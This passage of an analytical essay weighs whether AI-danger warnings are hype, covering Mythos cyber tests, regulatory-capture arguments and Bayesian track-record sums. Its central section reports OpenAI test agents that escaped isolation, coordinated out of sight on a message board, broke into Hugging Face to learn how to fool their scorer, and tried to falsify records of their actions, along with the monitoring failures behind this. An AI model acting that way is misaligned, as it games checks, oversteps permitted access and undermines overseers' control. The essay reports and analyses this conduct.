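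In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, interpreted this as a gain in ability within about a month. The Cooling Tower results support that, because no model had finished it before. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much, in either direction, about a quarter of the time by chance.

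The same post reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos in April. Ten attempts are too few to show that the two models were equal, since a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly succeed three times in ten. But GPT-5.5 did finish, which no model had done before that spring. The two were also close on AISI's shorter tasks. Six of these would take an expert eight hours or more. With a fairly tight limit on computing, Mythos solved all six every time, while GPT-5.5 solved five every time and solved the sixth after AISI removed the limit.

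Both sides can use the result from GPT-5.5. Anthropic had predicted that other developers would soon catch up, and one did within about five weeks. This speed makes the warning about the technology as a whole more credible. It also makes withholding one model less useful, much as the groups that rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019 weakened OpenAI's case for withholding it. Sacks had expected OpenAI to produce something similar within weeks and openly available models to catch up within six months.

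In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both did better than either trend predicted. AISI wasn't sure whether this was the start of a faster trend or an isolated jump, because it had only six long tasks to judge from.

### Doubts among security specialists

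Few specialists quoted in the coverage seem to have thought the model's abilities were imaginary. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported in April that experts agreed the capabilities mattered but disagreed about the most alarming claims. In the text that The Greek Courier reposted, the magazine also called Mythos the first system since GPT-2 that a major developer had deemed too dangerous for the public. It made the comparison as a matter of record and did not suggest that the alarm over Mythos would turn out like the alarm over GPT-2.

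In *Mythos or mirage*, written for Airbus Protect, a security consultancy with its own services to sell, Jowers (2026) told readers to look past the marketing. He was concerned about the extra work and risk a company takes on when it runs such a model against its own defences. This is a practical objection to buying the product as advertised, and it does not conflict with AISI's findings.

The harshest verdict came on 1 July, when *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026), in the Washington Examiner, reported that an expert considered Anthropic's dire warnings "pure hype". The article's summary line is about motive, and describes a company presenting itself as the only AI developer that people can trust, which Anthropic does. By then, however, a government institute had watched the model take over a simulated company network, which anyone calling the warnings *pure* hype had to explain. A video on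 the same page reported that the United States had just lifted export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, after the company added safeguards. The US government had therefore restricted Mythos as a security risk, though it may have been wrong to do so.

### Release and the remaining uncertainty

On 9 June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. In the picture caption, Fortune wrote that Anthropic had "initially deemed the model too dangerous to release". Readers who remembered GPT-2 would naturally see this as a faster repeat of the same events.

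The release was consistent with what Anthropic had written in April, when it gave its warning but said its eventual goal was to offer models of this class widely, once it had safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous output. OpenAI had restricted GPT-2 by model size, while Anthropic restricts who may use its model and for what. On 6 October, Anthropic updated its original announcement to describe three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply to use Mythos 5.1 and other models with fewer of the usual blocks. Six months after the warning, Anthropic was still withholding its models' strongest hacking abilities from ordinary customers.

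This makes the warning hard to check against events. OpenAI published all of GPT-2, so critics could argue that the model was freely available and had done little harm. Anthropic has not fully released Mythos, so a year without serious harm could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the safeguards and repairs worked.

The claim about technical ability has held up best. AISI confirmed that Mythos could carry out long attacks that earlier models could not finish, and wrote in May that defenders were reporting significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. Rivals caught up almost at once, as predicted, and the suggestion that Mythos was in a class of its own did not last, at least on AISI's tests. Those tests also do not support the leaked line about models that "far outpace the efforts of defenders", because they included no defenders. In April, Carlini and colleagues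 took the milder view that attackers might gain in the short term if developers were careless, but that defenders would benefit more in the end.

Anthropic's most worrying claim has had the least outside scrutiny. Carlini and colleagues wrote that engineers at the company with no formal security training had asked Mythos for a way to take over a machine remotely, gone to bed, and found a complete working exploit in the morning. If that is typical, many more people could carry out serious attacks. But Anthropic's engineers are not typical amateurs, and AISI tested what the model could do under the direction of specialists, not how much it would help a beginner.

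There is also no good evidence yet about damage. By November 2026, the headlines beside Nolan's article on Fortune's website included one about four major US systems that broke within six days and another about "rogue AI" attacking bank accounts and airline tickets. Neither headline mentions Mythos, and systems can break without anybody attacking them. To connect such failures with the April warning, investigators would have to show that attackers used a model of this kind and could not have managed with older tools. A critic who wants to show that the warning was inflated could check how many of the thousands of flaws the software's maintainers found to be real and serious.

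## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, the online hub for AI models, and OpenAI announced it in language that struck many people as advertising. In July 2026 critics applied the GPT-2 precedent to this attack, which had already happened, whereas Anthropic's warning about Mythos concerned possible attacks.

An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out and returns the result to the model. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag hacking exercises like those AISI had given Mythos. OpenAI had left out some of its products' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but failed to do either.

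Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The 17 July entry comes from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs begin leaving one another messages in shared software. A team at OpenAI notices some of this late in the month. |
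| 8 July | Agents in the hacking test set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown AI agent. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data. |
| 19–20 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its own agents to the break-in. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |
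| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, publish their own. |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. It had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was behind it.

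OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity. This was true but flattering, because the discovery came about a week after the break-in. Willison (2026), drawing on a talk OpenAI gave in August, reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found them already revoked. Singal gets this backwards by saying that Hugging Face contacted OpenAI.

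### What the August reports added

About 1,200 agents used the message board in the days around the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The investigators also found that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. This corrected the usual explanation, which OpenAI had given in July, that they broke in to get the test's solutions. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag and to fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the whole effort gained them nothing. OpenAI's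 own summary still calls looking up solutions "a primary driver", so the two accounts differ somewhat in emphasis.

Most of the trouble began with exercises that may have been unsolvable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

METR and Redwood were only partly independent of OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine, supplied the data and could remove anything that was not already public. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, partly to have AI agents read transcripts too long for people to read. They disclosed all this, and said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine how far the agents got into Hugging Face or whether OpenAI's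 safeguards were adequate. The best evidence that the break-in happened is still Hugging Face's, because it came from the victim before anyone had named OpenAI.

### Thickstun's comparison with GPT-2

John Thickstun, an assistant professor of computer science at Cornell, called the announcement "primarily a public-relations story promoted by OpenAI" in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, and part of a messaging campaign that began with GPT-2 in 2019. He said OpenAI explicitly tells people that its technology is dangerous, but wants them to conclude that it is powerful and deserves large investments and "privileged regulatory status".

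Thickstun treated the break-in as real. He said that language models were getting quite good at finding security flaws and that people could use this ability to break into systems, "as we see here". Some people on the social network Bluesky were less careful and told Casey Newton that the attack was a marketing stunt, he wrote in Platformer.

The stunt theory was already weak by 21 July. Hugging Face had described the intrusion five days before OpenAI said anything, and had reported it to the authorities. One post on X, which Marcel Weiß shared on his German-language blog, pointed out that anyone alleging a stunt was implicitly accusing either Hugging Face of lying to the police or OpenAI of deliberately committing a crime against another company and expecting to profit from the publicity.

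The complaint about OpenAI's framing is much stronger. OpenAI's headline said the two companies had "partner[ed]" to address a security incident, even though OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face. In the statement, OpenAI referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", included a chart comparing models' hacking abilities and invited security teams to apply for access. It also mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model", which some readers took to be its next product. A week later, OpenAI clarified that this was an internal prototype it had never meant to release.

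Security professionals noticed the tone too. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes Heather Ceylan, security chief at the software company Box, who found the presentation "a little too clean" because both companies came out looking great. Marcus Hutchins, a well-known hacker and security researcher, wrote that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers, not his marketing team, would have written his press release.

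OpenAI's word "unprecedented" drew most of the suspicion, but Hugging Face had made a similar claim before it knew who had attacked it. It wrote that the intrusion differed from anything it had handled because an AI system had driven it from end to end. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, calling it "an attack unlike anything we’ve seen before". Delangue had his own interests, since his company promotes open AI models and had used one to analyse the attack. Still, the August reports gave no reason to think "unprecedented" was too strong, since hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated had attacked another company together.

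The details OpenAI left out in July were mostly embarrassing. It called its test environment "highly isolated" and did not mention that a team had seen signs of trouble in late May. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) focused on those missed signs in August. Timnit Gebru, who runs an AI research institute, had suspected something similar. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) quotes her calling the announcement a masterclass in branding and marketing that underplayed the seriousness of the matter. Gebru and Thickstun both saw the announcement as public relations, but her version fits the later evidence better. OpenAI had advertised what its models could do and played down its own failure to supervise them.

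Hindustan Times added its own argument that "no one really cared" on 16 July and that the story needed OpenAI's publicity to take off. But Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the break-in on 20 July, the day before OpenAI spoke. The story did get much bigger after OpenAI's statement, but not necessarily because of how OpenAI worded it. An AI company admitting that its own agents attacked another company is bigger news than a break-in by unknown attackers.

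Thickstun's claim about motive is the hardest to check. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, answered that OpenAI had no real choice about disclosing, because Hugging Face had already reported the hack and OpenAI could not have hoped to keep its role secret. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks OpenAI sought publicity, but it doesn't address Hutchins's point, because a company that has to disclose its role can still choose how to describe it.

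OpenAI's own account of GPT-2 also counts against the idea of a single campaign running from 2019 to 2026. In 2025 the company described its caution over the model as out of proportion to the model's power, which is an odd thing to publish in the middle of a campaign built on that caution. It is also not clear who gained in the end. By late August OpenAI had locked away the prototype, paused some training of models meant for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue had also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences. Any assessment of who benefits from the story has to include these consequences, but they don't show what OpenAI's executives hoped for on 21 July, when they may not have foreseen them.

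Thickstun also made a forecast, which got less attention. He saw no reason to expect computer systems to become less secure if attackers and defenders have comparable AI, and he thought they might become more secure. But the two sides did not have comparable AI that week. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the material, and it had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines. Mowshowitz fairly replied that Hugging Face had never applied to the programmes that give defenders fuller access, but most organisations that get attacked won't have applied either.

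### The word "rogue"

As the details came out, critics argued less about whether OpenAI was showing off and more about how to describe what its agents had done. The BBC's headline, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, began "OpenAI says its AI went rogue". OpenAI's statement does not contain the word "rogue", just as its 2019 announcement never called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that the word let the company say "it's not us to blame, it's the model", but he was criticising OpenAI for a term that came from journalists. His mistake is partly understandable, because OpenAI had written that its models were "hyperfocused" and went "to extreme lengths", which does direct attention to the models.

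Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, made a similar argument in a post about two weeks after the disclosure. He accepted that the intrusion had happened, but wrote that OpenAI had built a system for breaking into computers, so nobody should be astonished that it broke into one. He added that the system had revealed no "surprising, devious new capability".

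Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word "rogue" is fair if it means behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, without implying malice. He also disputes that the system simply did as it was told, saying that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defended the word at more length. He listed the mitigating circumstances, including the missing safeguards and a test that practically suggested hacking. He then argued that "only doing what it was told" is no defence, because such systems were always expected to go wrong that way, as the AI does in the paperclip thought experiment.

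Despite their tone, Newport and Alexander agree that the incident was unsurprising. Newport concludes that ordinary people have little to worry about, while Alexander says that people who used to dismiss such events as speculation should now admit that they happen. Alexander's argument is stronger here. Expecting a failure doesn't make it less serious, and experts expected this one because of a theory that critics had called far-fetched.

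Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. Nobody has shown that the agents were "rogue" in the sense of forming their own hostile aims, but they plainly acted well outside what the operator wanted, which is another sense of the word. Alexander also mentions Samuel Hammond's stricter definition, which reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The July agents came closer to this than their critics allow, since they got onto the internet and tried to falsify records of their own actions. But Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher among the investigators, reported that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people.

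Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents. Those instructions would help to settle the argument between Woodward and Hobbhahn. If they told the agents to stay inside the test, Woodward's description is wrong. If they only told the agents to get the flag by any means, he has a stronger case, though OpenAI itself calls the agents' behaviour misaligned with their tasks.

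### Swarms, civilisations and flocks

The August reports quoted heavily from the agents' written reasoning, in which they called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote of "three consecutive secret AI civilizations". Newport objected to all of this vocabulary in response, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* He argued that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, and that the agents were probably echoing science fiction, much as Anthropic thought Claude had in the blackmail test. He thought that presenting selected quotations as signs of a plotting mind bordered on research malpractice.

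His warning about the quotations is sound, and it resembles the comparison with an actor that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute made about tests such as the blackmail experiment. But it mainly counts against claims about malice or consciousness. Without relying on the agents' reasoning, investigators can establish from logs that agents left each other messages and that hundreds of them then attacked the same company. A reader of Newport's blog also pointed out that saying the agents "believed" the scorer would check their methods is useful, because it predicts that they would have behaved differently without that belief.

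Newport also got an important fact wrong. He explained the "swarm" as the routine technique, used by many coding tools, of having one program split a long job into pieces and hand them to helpers. In fact, the agents in July were working on separate tasks and found one another without permission. Readers told him so, and to his credit he added a correction on 1 September, after looking more closely at METR's report. People who debunk alarming stories sometimes have to correct their own claims, and nobody seems to collect those cases.

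In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, Eryk Salvaggio proposed calling the agents "stochastic flocks", after the older jibe that language models are "stochastic parrots". He objected that "1,200 agents" sounds like 1,200 separate minds, when it is one model run 1,200 times. This is nearly right (a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity), and it helpfully corrects the talk of civilisations. But copies of a model don't all do the same thing. About 500 of the agents on the board never joined the attack. Some of them may have finished before it began, but others wrote that it was wrong and declined to take part.

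### Who was to blame

Newport blamed the incident on OpenAI's "sloppiness", and most later critics have agreed. He cited a Financial Times report that people had warned OpenAI its methods could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that the test seemed neither well contained nor well monitored. Salvaggio's main worry about the word "rogue" was that it hides these human decisions.

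OpenAI's findings support them. On many other projects, OpenAI used software that reads the agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run that monitoring on this test. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI also found that the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

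Salvaggio overstates his case in places. He writes that OpenAI turned off "all" the safety mechanisms, but it had kept some restrictions, which failed. He also writes that OpenAI gave the agents "no way to quit", but an agent could end its run at any time, and several did so to gather information for the others. However, an agent that stopped without a solution would fail the exercise, and OpenAI admits that its training had not done enough to reward stopping safely.

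Mowshowitz thinks that blaming carelessness is too comforting. By his account, OpenAI kept repairing its test environment and the model kept finding another way out. He concludes that better engineering alone will not contain a sufficiently capable system. OpenAI's timeline partly supports this. The company rebuilt the affected software in early July, and agents were back on the internet the day it finished. But it had left the test connected to a service that could reach the internet. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist formerly at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have found a way to cut the test off completely. Because OpenAI hadn't done so, July's failures don't show whether complete isolation would have worked.

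This disagreement matters more than the one over the word "rogue". Newport recommends strict liability for companies that run such tests, which could prevent most of the harm if he is right. But if Mowshowitz is right, even a careful company would eventually lose control of a capable enough model, and liability would mostly determine who pays for the damage.

Gary Marcus's posts show how far the criticism had moved by autumn. In July, *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* said that OpenAI and Anthropic love "playing the doom card" and called the episode a training exercise, "not a real-life incident", although Hugging Face's servers were real. Marcus already thought it should be a wake-up call. On 29 September, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that two employees had told executives the company was not monitoring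 its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible.

Marcus still wrote of "so-called rogue agents", which in his view do what their makers program them to do. But he no longer accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger, and he wanted its management replaced for ignoring it.

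## What the stories are used to argue, and whether the argument holds

Critics who cite the old alarms often treat them as a single record of failure, although the five cases have little in common.

| Case | Who made the claim | What the source withdrew | What critics usually leave out | Where it stands now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | No statement, though it later released the full model and judged the threat from unskilled users less immediate than it had thought | OpenAI said from the start that it was unsure about withholding the model | OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse. Cheap machine-written text arrived with later models. |
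| Drone simulation, 2023 | A US Air Force colonel | The whole event | No AI company or safety research group was involved | False |
| Claude blackmail test, 2025 | Anthropic | Nothing | The finished prompt produced blackmail again and again, in several companies' models | The result holds for an invented scenario. Nobody knows how often it would happen in ordinary use. |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic | Nothing, though it later released a similar model with safeguards | A British government institute tested the model and found that it could complete long attacks | Outside tests support the main technical claim. The predicted damage is still an open question. |
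| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Nothing about the break-in, though investigators corrected OpenAI's account of the agents' purpose | Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI said anything | Confirmed |

At most two of these count as failures, and the drone story was a false report rather than a failed forecast. Critics also use the list to argue different things. Opponents of regulation say companies exaggerate to get rules that favour them. Hype critics say warnings sell products and distract from the harm those products already do. Others claim only that a source with a poor record deserves less trust.

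### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic shared an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups, according to *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025).

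The argument works even if the danger is real. Much of the cost of obeying a safety law is fixed, because lawyers, tests and reports cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion in August 2026, so it would spend less than 0.01% of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half. Frightened legislators are more likely to pass such a law, so a company that would benefit from it has a reason to frighten them, and loses little if a warning turns out to be wrong.

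A researcher in artificial general intelligence made an earlier version of this case in The Conversation in 2023, the day after the one-sentence statement on extinction came out. The researcher wrote that competitors could copy ChatGPT because nearly everything needed to build it was in published papers. According to a memo supposedly leaked from Google, neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or protection against competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had then suggested that the US government license the developers it trusted. The researcher accepted that some regulation was appropriate but expected rushed rules to suffocate small and open-source projects.

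Sacks returned to the subject in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker claimed on All-In that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", and that Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself. Baker's story is hearsay, and critics who demand evidence from Anthropic should want a document or a named witness here too.

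Sacks had better arguments than Baker's anecdote. He wrote that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI" (DMVs are the American offices that issue driving licences), with models waiting for approval while China carried on without the same constraints. He also said that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while his own side considers it "too powerful to centralize". Even someone who believes all of Anthropic's warnings should take that last point seriously, because a dangerous technology is also dangerous when one company controls it.

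Amodei answered that many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or applied only to the most advanced models. Such an exemption would spare the start-up in the example above. It would do less for a company about to outgrow it, the kind most likely to become a serious competitor to Anthropic. Whether a law protects Anthropic from competition depends on where it sets the threshold and what it requires of companies above that threshold, and anyone can check both in the bill.

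Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, mostly sided with Amodei. He noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, though he conceded that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. But restaurants don't need billions of dollars' worth of computers, so their industry can absorb rules that might put a small AI developer out of business. Kahn also noted that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. This is a weak reply to Sacks, who worried that models would have to wait for tests before release. A labelling rule does not require that wait.

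The five stories provide little evidence for the charge of regulatory capture. The Air Force, whose colonel told the drone story, had no competitors to shut out. The GPT-2 paper recommended that governments monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically and measure its progress, and Willison noted that Clark still stood by this in 2024. Governments could do much of this without imposing costs on start-ups. The blackmail test is better evidence, because a member of the team said its purpose was to have something to describe to policymakers. But people who sincerely feared such behaviour would also want to tell policymakers about it.

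Altman's request for licences is stronger evidence of regulatory capture than any failed warning. The text of a bill that Anthropic had helped write would be too. A company could capture its regulator without giving any false warnings, and might gain nothing from giving them.

Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. His reply doesn't answer a complaint about state laws. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes the idea that AI safety talk is merely a commercial tactic as a convenient line for accelerationists. The idea could still be true, just as Anthropic's warnings could be true and also convenient for Anthropic.

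### The charge of marketing

Hype critics start from the same suspicion but usually favor the opposite policy. They argue that a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, and that newspapers will print the claim for free. Jones writes that other companies would pay a high price for a tenth of the coverage AI executives get. The critics also argue that legislators have limited time, and that worrying about hypothetical machines leaves them less of it to deal with existing companies.

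Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, made the second point in Prospect, arguing that if governments build regulation around "a future fantasy", they "lose sight of where the real power lies". The magazine itself lists harms that today's AI already causes, including stolen intellectual property, data centres' heavy power use, lost jobs and hidden harm to the people who prepare training data.

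Jones wants tougher rules and more openness about training data and how models work, and he cites a figure of 89% public support for regulation. Like Sacks, he suspects regulatory capture, but he fears that the industry's warnings will produce the wrong kind of regulation, while Sacks fears they will produce too much.

He also calls the existential threat "very real", though not apocalyptic, and mentions AI building bioweapons or attacking critical infrastructure. Prospect also accepts that malicious people could use AI to disrupt essential parts of the internet. Anthropic's warning about Mythos concerned attacks of this kind, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company. Hype critics can fairly object to how the two companies described these events, but the events are examples of dangers that the critics themselves say are present.

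Baker also contradicts the claim that fear sells. He complained that Amodei's warnings were bad for business, and blamed them for turning the public against AI and feeding local opposition to data centres. He and the hype critics could both be right, because a bank shopping for security software may react differently from a family living next to a planned data centre. Anyone who says that fear sells should therefore specify which customers they mean.

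Sales figures don't show whether the Mythos warning won Anthropic any business. The company's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, soon after the warning. But Kahn's summary of a Bloomberg report attributes the growth partly to demand for Anthropic's coding tools, which businesses might have bought anyway. Evidence that the warning led to sales would have to come from customers, such as security chiefs who signed up because of it.

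Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause of the public's distrust. He thought a fairer criticism was that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. Critics who judge companies by their predictions should count those promises too. Jones does, citing Bill Gates's 2004 promise to get rid of spam within two years and Elon Musk's claim fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within a decade. Accelerationists who cite GPT-2 seldom hold the industry's optimistic forecasts to the same standard.

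### What a motive proves

Sacks and the hype critics both argue from the speaker's motive, but a speaker with a motive can still be right. Suppose that before hearing from the company that made a new model, someone thinks there is a 20% chance the model is dangerous. If the company would warn the public just as readily about a safe model as about a dangerous one, its warning is not evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 20%. The warning should lower the estimate only if the company warns more often about safe models than about dangerous ones, and nobody has argued that Anthropic or OpenAI does.

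An outside test can move the estimate much further. Suppose 20 of every 100 models are dangerous, and a government laboratory's tests flag 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. The tests would then flag 16 dangerous models and 8 safe ones, so a positive result would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 67%. This is why the British results on Mythos matter more than anything Anthropic wrote about its own model.

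A financial interest also can't disqualify only one side, since people on both sides have one. Sacks is a venture capitalist and Baker is an investor. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic against Sacks, belongs to a firm that has invested in it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). If a financial interest were enough to refute a speaker, it would refute almost everyone prominent in this dispute.

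Motive is a better guide to what a speaker may have left out. A company with something to gain can mislead people with statements that are all true, as OpenAI did in July when it praised its models' hacking abilities without mentioning that staff had noticed signs of trouble in May. A good outside check therefore has to cover what a company would prefer not to show, which is harder to arrange because the company usually controls access.

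### A poor record, in numbers

The most reasonable argument from the old stories is that if a source has raised false alarms before, people should believe its next one less, whether it was lying, careless or unlucky. Jason Calacanis alluded to this when he asked on All-In whether Mythos was "the boy who cried wolf".

A simple calculation shows how much less. Someone with no view of a source's reliability can assume that the share of its warnings that turn out to be sound is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. Under it, the chance that the source's first warning is sound is 1/2.

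Now suppose the source raises two false alarms. For any given p, the chance of that is (1 − p)², which is high for unreliable sources and low for reliable ones. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives each value of p a weight in proportion to that chance. The new expected value is the weighted average of p:

∫ p(1 − p)² dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)² dp = (1/12) ÷ (1/3) = 1/4

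(Both integrals run from 0 to 1.) If the source then issues a warning that outsiders confirm, the weights become p(1 − p)² and the average rises to (1/30) ÷ (1/12) = 2/5. A shortcut, called Laplace's rule of succession, is to add one to the number of sound warnings and divide by the total number of warnings plus two.

Two false alarms halve the expected chance that a source's next warning is sound, and one sound warning after them restores more than half of what was lost. These estimates are very uncertain. After the two false alarms, there is still a 12.5% chance that most of the source's warnings are sound, and after the sound warning this rises to about 31%.

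A 1/4 chance can still justify taking precautions. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $10 million loss, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above one in ten. A poor record can justify asking for more evidence and cheaper precautions, but only a very long run of false alarms justifies ignoring a source that warns of large losses.

All of this depends on the list of past warnings being complete. Suppose a laboratory has issued ten warnings and five were sound. Laplace's rule then gives its next warning a 1/2 chance of being sound. A critic who counts only two of the false alarms gets 1/4, and an admirer who counts only three of the successes gets 4/5. Both can describe each case accurately and still badly misjudge the laboratory.

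Incomplete lists also spread easily. Summify, a website that summarises podcasts by machine, describes GPT-2 as a model that was presented as potentially dangerous but "ultimately became a 'nothing burger'". This looks like a glossary entry, but it repeats Chamath Palihapitiya's opinion and omits both OpenAI's doubts and what later models could do.

The calculation also assumes that all the warnings came from the same source. The figure of 2/5 fits the cases here only if everyone who raises an alarm about AI counts as one source, with GPT-2 and the drone as its false alarms and Hugging Face as its success. Sorting them by speaker gives different answers. (The table leaves out the blackmail test, which was an experiment and not a forecast, and Mythos, because the predicted damage is still an open question.)

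| Whose record | False alarms | Confirmed | Expected chance that the next is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who raises an alarm about AI | GPT-2, drone | Hugging Face | 2/5 |
| Colonel Hamilton | Drone | None | 1/3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-2 | None | 1/3 |
| Hugging Face | None | Break-in | 2/3 |
| Anthropic | None | None | 1/2 |
| Anthropic, if it inherits GPT-2 from Amodei and Clark | GPT-2 | None | 1/3 |

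If the British tests count as confirming the Mythos warning, Anthropic's figure rises to 2/3, or to 1/2 if the GPT-2 case also counts as Anthropic's. One or two cases are too few to estimate anyone's reliability, but these figures show how much the result depends on which source each story is attributed to. Hamilton's slip is a reason to doubt Hamilton's next anecdote. It is no more a reason to doubt Anthropic than Hugging Face's accurate report of a break-in by OpenAI's agents is a reason to trust OpenAI.

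It can still be fair to group some speakers together. Palihapitiya was entitled to hold GPT-2 against Anthropic, since two of the people who announced it later helped found the company. News outlets can also be judged on their record. Many repeated Hamilton's story before anyone had confirmed it, which is a reason to wait a day or two before believing the next astonishing report about AI. That lesson is about how news outlets check stories, and it would also apply if Hamilton had invented a crash involving an ordinary aircraft.

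Treating "the field" as a single source is the hardest choice to defend. The field includes engineers who test software for security holes, philosophers who write about extinction, and researchers who think both groups have the wrong priorities. They don't agree on what to warn about, so they can't have a single track record.

The third assumption is that the cases are alike. OpenAI forecast how strangers might use a text generator, Hamilton described an event that had not happened, and Hugging Face reported a real break-in. An honest, competent forecaster can still be wrong, but someone reporting on the past has much less excuse for error. The confirmed case is also limited evidence for AI companies' predictions, because accurately reporting a break-in is easier than predicting one.

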